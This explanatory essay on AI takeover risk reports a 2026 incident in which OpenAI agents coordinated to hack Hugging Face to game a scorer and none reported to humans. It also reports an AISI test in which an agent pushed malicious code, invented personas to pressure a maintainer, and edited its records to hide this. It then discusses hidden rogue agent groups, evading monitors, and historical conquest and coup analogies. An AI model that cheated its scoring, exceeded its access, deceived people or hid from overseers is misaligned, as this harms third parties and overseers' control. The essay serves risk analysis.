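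Ethical refusals were rare. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept looking around in them. A third asked to email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

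The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did so. Among 1,200 people deciding independently, as among the accomplices in a large coup, someone would almost certainly have talked. The agents' silence is good evidence that copies of a model tend to make the same choice, or that each was very unlikely to report. It is weaker evidence of loyalty, because some agents saw no obvious way to contact anyone and none looked for one.

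### What the agents wanted

The best evidence on motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. The investigators had AI agents read the 100 agents' reasoning and list every motive expressed in it.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
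| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of them. None of the agents in the table pursued control of OpenAI or Hugging Face for its own sake. But the third and fourth rows look like small-scale instrumental convergence, because those agents were collecting access before they had a specific use for it.

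The table is less reliable than it looks, because the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. The agents that compiled it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so it may have made the attackers seem kinder and better organised than they were. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but say their method wouldn't reliably have caught it. They also couldn't rerun the internal research model to see whether it would have behaved differently on a solvable task.

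OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### A joint effort or a shared exam

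One reading of the incident is that agents without lasting goals sustained a long joint effort. Each had a single task and a limited budget, yet the projects passed from agent to agent and eventually to another model. A few of the agents on the board even had tasks they could solve. If this is right, showing that no individual model has a settled goal doesn't rule out a group of them pursuing one.

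On a more reassuring view, the test gave the agents a narrow goal that would have ended with the test. Agents facing similar impossible tasks would each have had a reason to find out how their answers were scored. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their tasks. According to OpenAI's report, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents spent far more time discussing the hardest problems, and concluding that some were impossible seems to have led them to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved.

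The scoring gave the agents little reason to stop. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. An agent whose only goal was a high score therefore had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

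These accounts are fairly compatible. The exam explains why the agents wanted the same thing, and the message board how they pursued it for longer than many of them lasted. OpenAI also unintentionally prolonged the effort by starting more agents on the same test on 10 and 11 July. A narrow goal can therefore support a long project as long as somebody keeps giving it to new agents. That is only partly reassuring, because companies routinely give thousands of agents the same instructions.

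The exam doesn't easily explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. Their training might, since OpenAI had taught them to work together through an approved tool. Researchers could test how much the effort depended on the exam by leaving an unfinished project on a message board where new agents would find it, and giving those agents unrelated tasks they could solve. If the agents read the notes and returned to their own tasks, the goal probably came from the exam. If they spent much of their budget on the unfinished project, a group's aim could spread to agents that had no use for it.

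### How near this comes to takeover

Cotra feels that the incident is more than half of the way from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, starting with a takeover of the AI company itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she explained that AIs that cheated earlier typically planned minutes or hours ahead. The agents in this incident took on projects that lasted days and might have needed weeks. They also wanted general resources and were willing to make sacrifices for one another.

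Cotra's main worry is that agents will learn to start new agents that no person knows about. In July each agent had to plan around its own task and budget. A hidden group could write its own instructions, such as "help the others cheat", and work without a budget or deadline. It might then recruit each new model the company trained, while the company handed more of its work to AI. Cotra thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up such a group within six months, unless companies greatly improve their security.

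In this story, a short-term goal becomes a long-term one because an agent writes it down without an end date. No single model needs a goal about the distant future, as long as enough new agents follow the instruction. But the instruction could change as it passes through thousands of agents. Cotra expects the group to evolve toward keeping itself going. That is possible, but the group might also split into factions or spend its time on something harmless.

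She finds it comforting that the July agents hardly thought about people, but she thinks this was probably an accident, because the paper they read described an automated scorer. If it had described human reviewers, the agents might have put the same effort into deceiving them. That deception would have been harder to sustain, because people can change their methods when they become suspicious, and the imagined scorer never did.

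"More than half of the way" describes how much the agents' behaviour had changed, not how likely takeover is, and the rest of the way could be much harder. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, which is also a personal judgement, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). At the other extreme, The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, as saying that public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up lasting hidden groups inside OpenAI after 12 July. But that evidence is also consistent with many other possibilities, and nobody has published any sign that such a group exists.

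ITWeb objects to calling the agents self-sufficient. They earned no money, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. This is a good reason to doubt that they could have survived for long on the open internet. It is less reassuring about a group of agents hidden inside an AI company, because the company would be paying for their machines without knowing it.

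## Whether one unusually persistent system among many is enough

A single coordinator influenced the work of many of the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July. If one persistent agent can have that much influence, the typical model's lack of a lasting goal may not be very reassuring. People send language models billions of queries a day, and the outcome could depend on the most goal-directed run rather than the typical one. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio raises a similar concern about whole systems. He writes that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it isn't clear how they would prevent anyone from also building a dangerous one.

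### How rare behaviour adds up

Suppose one run in 10,000 takes up an aim that nobody gave it and persists despite obstacles. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs does this is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

where ε is the chance for a single run. For 10,000 runs this gives

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In a million runs one would expect about 100 persistent ones, and it is practically certain that there would be at least one.

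Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, observed rare behaviour adding up in this way. They gave five small, safety-trained chat models 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When they took one answer per question, always choosing the likeliest next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions and Qwen to 64 per cent. The experiment judged single answers, so it doesn't show how often a model would pursue an aim persistently during a run.

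Sampling 10,000 answers takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried a shortcut. They altered a model's internal activity to make the model less safe, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the difference. If the altered version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an appearance. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

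They also found that innocently rewording a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A rate of one in 10,000 may therefore be an average over many situations with almost no risk and a few with a high risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risk from the worst prompts grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts might produce some behaviour once in 100 million attempts, the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000, the worst of 10,000 once in 100, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A developer who tested only 100 prompts would not see the behaviour, but could use the trend to predict it. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of their tests on misuse.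 The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those people will actually send, and it would fail on a model that could tell them apart and behaved better in tests.

### What else an outlier needs

A run with a persistent aim can take over only if it also has ability, access to something worth controlling, and time, and if nobody stops it. The table starts with a million runs. Each row's share is invented and applies only to the runs left by the row above.

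| Requirement | Share that meets it | Expected runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Persists in an unwanted aim | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Is able enough to seize important systems | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Has access to them | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Has enough time and budget | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |
| Nobody stops it | 1 in 20 | 0.01 |

An expected number of 0.01 means roughly a 1 per cent chance that at least one run in a batch of a million gets through. That is far below the near-certainty in the first row, but after a hundred such batches the chance would be back at 63 per cent.

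The last four shares would also tend to rise together as AI improved. If each doubled, the expected number would rise sixteenfold, to 0.16. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives reasons to expect something like this. People will give more capable AIs more access and check their work less, and such AIs will be better at escaping control. The author guesses, with great uncertainty, that without special precautions AIs that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of takeover, rising to 25 per cent for AIs that could fully automate the research. The author adds that an AI that had escaped its developer would still have to outcompete humanity, so a run that met every condition in the table would not yet have taken over.

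METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

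### When runs share a flaw

All runs of a model use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they may share a flaw. In each row below, an average of one run in 10,000 is persistent, but the aim arises in a different way.

| How the aim arises | Chance of at least one in 10,000 runs | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, independently in each run | 63% | 1.6 |
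| The model has a 1% chance of a flaw that affects 1% of its runs | 1% | 100 |
| The model has a 0.01% chance of a flaw that affects every run | 0.01% | 10,000 |

If one persistent run could cause a disaster alone, shared flaws would make a disaster less likely than the same average number of independent accidents would, because the persistent runs would be concentrated in a few models and most models would have none. If a disaster required hundreds of persistent runs working together, independent accidents would almost never produce enough of them, so a shared flaw would be the main danger.

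A shared flaw is also easier to find than a rare independent accident. In 500 test runs, developers would almost certainly see a flaw that affected 1 per cent of runs, but would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing an independent one-in-10,000 accident. This advantage disappears if the flaw also makes systems behave well in tests.

### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in July, it saw how unevenly bad behaviour can be spread. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

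| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to trick other people, and their AI coding tools, into running harmful code.

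The average of 0.16 actions per run describes these results poorly, because 112 runs had none and one agent took most of the actions. This supports the idea that the typical run can be a bad guide to the worst one. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, far more often than a one-in-10,000 accident would happen. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier one had left behind. The 44 clean runs from the other five models are weak evidence that those models were safe. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, all 44 would still be clean about 10 per cent of the time.

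AISI made trouble more likely by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not telling the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to finish the task. AISI can't yet tell when the agents knew that their actions were real. It attributes those actions to the agents' attempts to finish the assigned task, so they are better evidence of unusual persistence than of an aim that would have outlasted the test.

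The agent failed to meet the last requirement in the earlier table because people stopped it. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened some of it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

### One system against the rest

If one run in a million is unusually persistent and evades its overseers, it still has only about a millionth of the computing power that all the runs use. That matters a lot if Barak is right that the danger depends on relative power.

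An unusually persistent AI could face opposition from other AI systems as well as people. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that a takeover would threaten the plans of many AIs, including some that don't share human values, so they would have a strong reason to fight back. An AI that wanted an enormous number of paperclips might do better to sell its services and buy paperclips with the money. It could try to win its rivals over, but Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs help from AIs with different values should expect less power for its own values. If it split power equally with nine partners, it might get a tenth, which makes a risky attempt less attractive.

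Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion among AI systems becomes harder as their knowledge and roles become more varied, especially when some of them are auditors or competitors. This is a good argument for using another company's model to watch an agent. Monitoring offers less protection when every watcher is a copy of the system it watches.

Rival systems also need a reason to intervene. If the typical model pursues only its current task, as many critics of the takeover argument believe, it has no reason of its own to resist a takeover. A million harmless bookkeeping agents might keep working while one outlier stole the company's passwords. They would act as a check only if someone made guarding against outliers part of their job.

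Finally, a persistent run may not be good at what it persists in. An agent that used its whole budget retrying the same wrong password would be persistent but would make no progress. Runs of the same model have much the same abilities, so the most persistent one is not obviously more skilled than the others.

### How an outlier could gain on the rest

A big enough lead would let one system win before the others could respond. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, both philosophers, model this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their simplest model, two power-seeking AIs develop one after the other, and the leader defeats its rival if

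attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack and the rival needs 10 to prepare a defence. A rival 15 days behind will be ready on day 25 and survive, but one 25 days behind won't be ready until day 35, which is too late. The model assumes that the two can't make a deal and that an attack always succeeds against a rival without a defence.

A capability lead rescues the outlier argument only if the most capable system is also the unusually persistent one. If persistence is a one-in-10,000 accident unrelated to ability, the most capable system will almost certainly not be unusually persistent. An unusually persistent run of the newest model would be more capable than older models, but not more capable than other runs of the same model. Its best chance might come inside the company that built it, before anyone else had a comparable model to use as a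 guard. This objection is weaker if the same training makes models both more capable and more persistent, as Soares expects.

An outlier could also increase its share by copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be more than a million after 20 days. But if each doubling carried a one-in-five chance of detection, the outlier would have only about a 1 per cent chance of getting that far undetected. Copying the weights might not help if the run became persistent by chance or because of something it had read, since a fresh copy would probably be as ordinary as the rest. The outlier would have to pass on its notes or instructions too. It might do just as well by recruiting ordinary runs, as the coordinators did in the attack on Hugging Face.

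### When the extreme matters and when the average does

The most extreme run matters most when a single success is enough and people can't easily undo it, for example if one run smuggled out the weights of a very powerful model. It matters less when the outcome depends on what many systems do, just as one fanatical voter can't decide a town's election. When one success is enough, making extreme runs ten times rarer helps less than it sounds. If one run in 10,000 were that extreme, a million runs would still include about ten of them after the reduction.

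The average matters more when control depends on who directs most of the world's computing power, money or robots, because ordinary systems can then outweigh a few outliers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values and could protect people as part of a coalition. The two philosophers tentatively consider the second case safer, although people might die in wars between the AIs.

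Adding more runs increases the number of outliers much faster than it increases how extreme they are. If persistence followed a normal distribution, the most persistent of 10,000 runs would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the most persistent of a million about 4.9. Training that made every run one standard deviation more persistent would then raise the maximum about as much as increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million. Nobody has measured the real distribution, which might have more extreme cases than a normal distribution.

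## What past seizures of power by people show

People have often tried to seize power over groups much larger than their own, and none of them was an ideal agent. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for AI Impacts, argues that some of these attempts show what an AI could do. Its cases come from the early sixteenth century, when small bands of Spaniards and Portuguese took control of huge territories.

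In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that conquerors don't need to beat everyone at once. They can win a small fight, gain allies from it, and use those allies in the next one. A force that started with 500 people and doubled after every victory would have 128,000 after eight. He was responding to the view that an AI starting out in a laboratory with hardly any money or equipment would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

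### Three small forces

| Leader | Own force | What he took | Trouble on his own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men on landing | The capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people | An army came to arrest him |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers on arrival | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | He fought a civil war against other conquistadors |
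| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | He took Malacca against a rival's orders, and rivals at home later got him demoted |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it has few resources, knows little about the place, quarrels internally and has only somewhat better technology and diplomacy than its opponents. He thinks the Spaniards' diplomatic advantage came mostly from experience. According to his follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard what had happened to the Aztecs. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months.

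The conquistadors' infighting is the part of this history most relevant to whether AI takeover requires coherence. They took an empire while fighting one another, so Kokotajlo expects that AIs could take over while competing fiercely, though he adds that the conquistadors were presumably united in the ways that mattered.

### How the conquest of Mexico went

Cortés didn't set out with a plan to besiege Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had put him in charge of an expedition to explore and trade, then tried to stop him from leaving. Cortés sailed anyway and landed in 1519. He had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little about its weapons or tactics. To escape Velázquez's authority, his men founded a town, and its council appointed him to a command directly under the king of Spain. Cortés also disabled his ships so that nobody could retreat in them.

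On the way inland, the Spaniards fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Aztec emperor, Montezuma, let the Spaniards into his capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people. In the traditional account, Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him.

In 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with about twice as many men as Cortés had. (Velázquez stayed in Cuba, though Kokotajlo writes in his summary that the governor landed in person.) Cortés left 200 men in the capital, marched to the coast, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, which set off a revolt. Cortés returned to the capital, where the Aztecs besieged him too. Montezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out of the city at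 night with heavy losses.

That ended any plan to rule through the emperor. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala and made a new one. They recruited more of the Aztecs' enemies and built 13 boats, which they could do only because they happened to have a shipbuilder with them. When the final assault began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so around 99 per cent of his army was local.

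The expedition was very different from the planner in *Superintelligence*. It changed its aims along the way, its members caused the revolt that nearly destroyed it, and its most useful reinforcements came from an army sent to arrest its leader. But the Spaniards kept trying to gain wealth and power in Mexico after their first plan collapsed, and spent most of a year preparing a second. Although they foresaw events badly, they had a lasting aim and fairly good execution coherence.

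Cortés could also expect Velázquez to arrest him if he returned to Cuba, so even a risky campaign may have looked better than giving up. In Carlsmith's terms, his best peaceful alternative was poor. An AI that expected its developers to retrain it might be in a similar position, if it cared about what happened afterwards. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* draws a related comparison, which assumes that some AIs would expect to lose power relative to others.

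### Whose conquest it was

Many historians would object to the conquest story itself, regardless of how it applies to AI. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003, says that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

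The Tlaxcalans had good reasons for joining the Spaniards. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that they gave the Spaniards tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. States in the region usually dominated and taxed the people they defeated without governing them directly, so Tlaxcala had no reason to expect the kind of rule that Spain imposed. Tlaxcala did, however, keep some autonomy for the rest of the century.

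Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, goes further. According to a review by Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall thinks Cortés was a mediocrity and that the captains of the various Spanish factions made the key decisions. The Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned a massacre along the way that historians had long blamed on Cortés. Montezuma brought the Spaniards into his palace to add them to his collection of curiosities, much as he collected wolves, and was not their captive puppet. His motive is hard to prove, but Cortés's own letters to the king are a poor source on how much Cortés controlled.

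If Restall is right, the case is even stronger evidence that people can end up on the winning side of a conquest without a brilliant plan or a single leader. But it no longer shows 500 people conquering millions, because the Spaniards were a small part of a very large coalition. An AI in their position would need an ally like Tlaxcala, a powerful group that already wanted to overthrow someone and thought the AI would be useful.

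Kokotajlo can accept much of this. He has always described conquest as one side persuading people to obey it. He suggests imagining a conflict in which people with AI advisers beat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. He also asks why no local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards to prevail. That question is harder to answer if, as Restall argues, the Tlaxcalans took so much of the initiative. Part of the answer must be what later arrived from across the ocean.

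### Smallpox and the Spanish crown

Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Restall attributes most of the outcome of the Spanish conquests to disease, native disunity and steel swords, and says the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Smallpox probably didn't come with Cortés. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* notes that symptoms appear within a week or two of infection, so if he had brought it, an outbreak would have appeared soon after he landed. Some accounts say it came with the expedition sent to arrest him.

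Kokotajlo replies that disease had no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had got a long way before the epidemic, which also killed many of his allies, including some prominent Tlaxcalans. He adds that the epidemic helped Cortés mainly by causing chaos, which can have other causes. One could add that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, so even if an epidemic had killed nine in ten of the defenders, his original force would still have faced odds of about a hundred to one. That is a fair reply to the claim that disease explains everything, but it also shows how much Cortés needed his allies.

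Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before he read a long history of the two American conquests. He was 80 per cent confident that, after reading it, he would give Cortés more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without the disease, and he later judged that he had been right. Few people who argue from history try this. But he graded his own predictions, and the book was a nineteenth-century history that appears to be by William Prescott. Dyck's essay criticises Prescott's tradition for treating the conquest as the work of a few great men. When a commenter recommended Restall and other modern historians, Kokotajlo replied that their books looked more tendentious than the old one, though he was willing to read them.

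He also says that the conquests were more or less complete before Spain or Portugal gave much help. Dyck reports Restall's similar view that the conquistadors were free agents whom later writers portrayed as soldiers of the king. But Kokotajlo acknowledges that people may have listened to Cortés and Pizarro only because they claimed to speak for a powerful state. Afonso did act for one, carrying out a plan he had helped the Portuguese king make, with better ships than his opponents had and more support from home.

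None of the three cases shows a small group winning without either outside help or a disaster among its opponents. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but he had a state's support and took ports rather than an empire. Cortés and Pizarro had less support from home, but they attacked empires that were suffering from disease and internal conflict.

The crown mattered even more for keeping power. Spain needed about forty years to secure Peru, and Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete everywhere at the end of the sixteenth century. The first conquerors often lost power. Pizarro's rivals killed him in 1541, and the king sent a viceroy to govern Mexico while Cortés was still alive. Spanish rule lasted because the crown kept sending officials, settlers and soldiers after the first conquerors were gone.

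One commenter told Kokotajlo that Europeans hadn't really conquered these places, since most people there came under their control only much later. He answered that the important moment is when people lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century. This fits the definition of takeover as control that others can't reverse. It also makes the adventurers' own contribution harder to judge, because a thousand Spaniards could probably have been driven out if nobody had come to replace them.

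### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo rejects the objection that he chose three lucky winners, because the three came from the same small region at about the same time, and because Cortés and Pizarro took the two largest empires in the Americas. There was no long list of similar empires that Spaniards had attacked without success. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved.

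Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include the first attempts to conquer Yucatan and a journey into Amazonia. Dyck describes another failure, Pedro de Alvarado's 1534 expedition to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of its members died in the snow of the Andes, and the survivors found that another conquistador had got there first.

A few spectacular successes can happen even when the odds are poor. Suppose 30 expeditions set out, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a great conquest. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

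1 − 0.9³⁰ − 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.82

although any particular expedition will probably fail. These numbers are invented, and the real expeditions differed a lot in what they attacked. As with rare runs of a model, though, low odds for each attempt are only limited comfort when there are many attempts.

### Why plotters go to the radio station

Coups are better evidence about the odds of success, because political scientists have counted the failures as well as the successes. Coups also show how a few people can take over a state whose army could easily crush them.

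In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on coups in Ghana, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is mostly a problem of coordination. Officers don't want to start a civil war or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters win if they can make everyone believe that their success is already certain. This is why they go to the radio station early, even if it has no military value. Singh rejects the common ideas that a coup works like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election inside the armed forces, which the more popular side wins.

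Suppose a commander values being on the winning side at 1 and being on the losing side at 0, and attaches an extra value b to staying loyal to the government. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, he should join it when

q > (1 − q) + b

A commander who prefers the government, with b at 0.4, still joins the coup once q, his estimate of its chance of success, is above 0.7. If he favours the plotters instead, with b at −0.4, he still stays loyal while q is below 0.3. The coup's real chance depends on how many commanders join, so a convincing announcement that it has succeeded can cause it to succeed.

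In May 1979 Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer in Ghana, led a mutiny that failed, and the government put him on trial. On 4 June soldiers freed him, he went on the radio, and the government fell the same day. By contrast, the plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they looked nervous on television, while the news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Their coup collapsed within three days.

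Kokotajlo explains the conquistadors' success much as Singh explains coups. He says a conqueror has to offer a better "Schelling point" (a choice people settle on because they expect others to) than rival rulers do. Neither a conqueror nor a coup leader needs to be stronger than everyone else combined. The crucial part of a coup may also last only hours, so it needs little persistence.

### How often coups succeed

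Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published a dataset of coups in 2011. They counted open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader, and called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least a week. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded:

227 / 457 ≈ 0.50

Ordinary people, despite their confusion and rivalries, can therefore overthrow a government fairly often. But the figure covers only people who already had a position inside the state and presumably acted when they thought their chances were good. It also leaves out plots that the police discovered early or that the plotters abandoned. Nobody knows how many of those there were, but if there were two for every open attempt, only about one plot in six would succeed.

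Holding office for a week is also far short of having control that others can't reverse. Rawlings handed power to an elected government within four months of his first coup, then overthrew that government at the end of 1981. Many coup leaders lose power to the next coup. The same coordination among officers that brings them in can remove them as soon as officers expect someone else to win.

### What the plotters had that a model may lack

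These cases are good evidence that an agent need not be perfectly coherent to seize power. Cortés's expedition repeatedly revised its plans, and its factions did not share one consistent ranking of outcomes. Judging by how many coups fail, plotters misjudge their colleagues about half the time. Officers with these inconsistencies are still a serious threat to their governments.

However, the successful ones had a lot more than ability, most obviously ambitions that lasted. Cortés had been in the Caribbean for about fifteen years when he sailed for Mexico, and he still wanted wealth and rank after the rout of 1520. Rawlings tried again after a failure that could have led to his death. A model whose aims last only as long as its instructions might have stopped at either point, unless notes, other agents or a person brought it back to the project.

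The Spaniards also had bodies, so Velázquez had to send an army across the sea to try to stop Cortés. He couldn't cut off a power supply or delete him, as an operator might with a model. A few hundred armed men in a palace can threaten an emperor directly, but a model needs people or robots to do that for it. A model does have some advantages the Spaniards lacked, since it can copy itself and doesn't need food.

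Loyalty also helped. Many of the Spaniards belonged to companies of relatives and neighbours who shared the profits, so they had reason to stay together even while they argued about who was in charge. Officers who plot a coup have often known one another for years. Copies of a model might cooperate more easily than these people did, but some of these people's loyalty came from expecting to live with one another afterwards.

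Finally, other people knew how to deal with them. The Tlaxcalans could judge the Spaniards as possible allies, and several local ruling families arranged marriages with conquistadors. A colonel can make himself president over the radio because listeners already know what it means for a colonel to take over. If a language model announced that it now ran the country, few commanders would expect the others to obey it, so by Singh's reasoning few would obey. It would do better to speak through a general or fake a broadcast from one. It would then depend on the general, much as Cortés depended on Tlaxcala, or on nobody checking whether the broadcast was real.

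A mutiny that escalates into a coup may be the closest example of a seizure of power without a lasting aim. In March 2012, soldiers in Mali who were angry about how their government was fighting a rebellion marched on the presidential palace, and the president fled. The soldiers seem to have had little idea what to do next, and within weeks their leader agreed to a civilian interim president under pressure from neighbouring countries. A sudden grievance was enough to bring down a government, but the soldiers already had weapons and comrades, and they couldn't keep the power they had taken.
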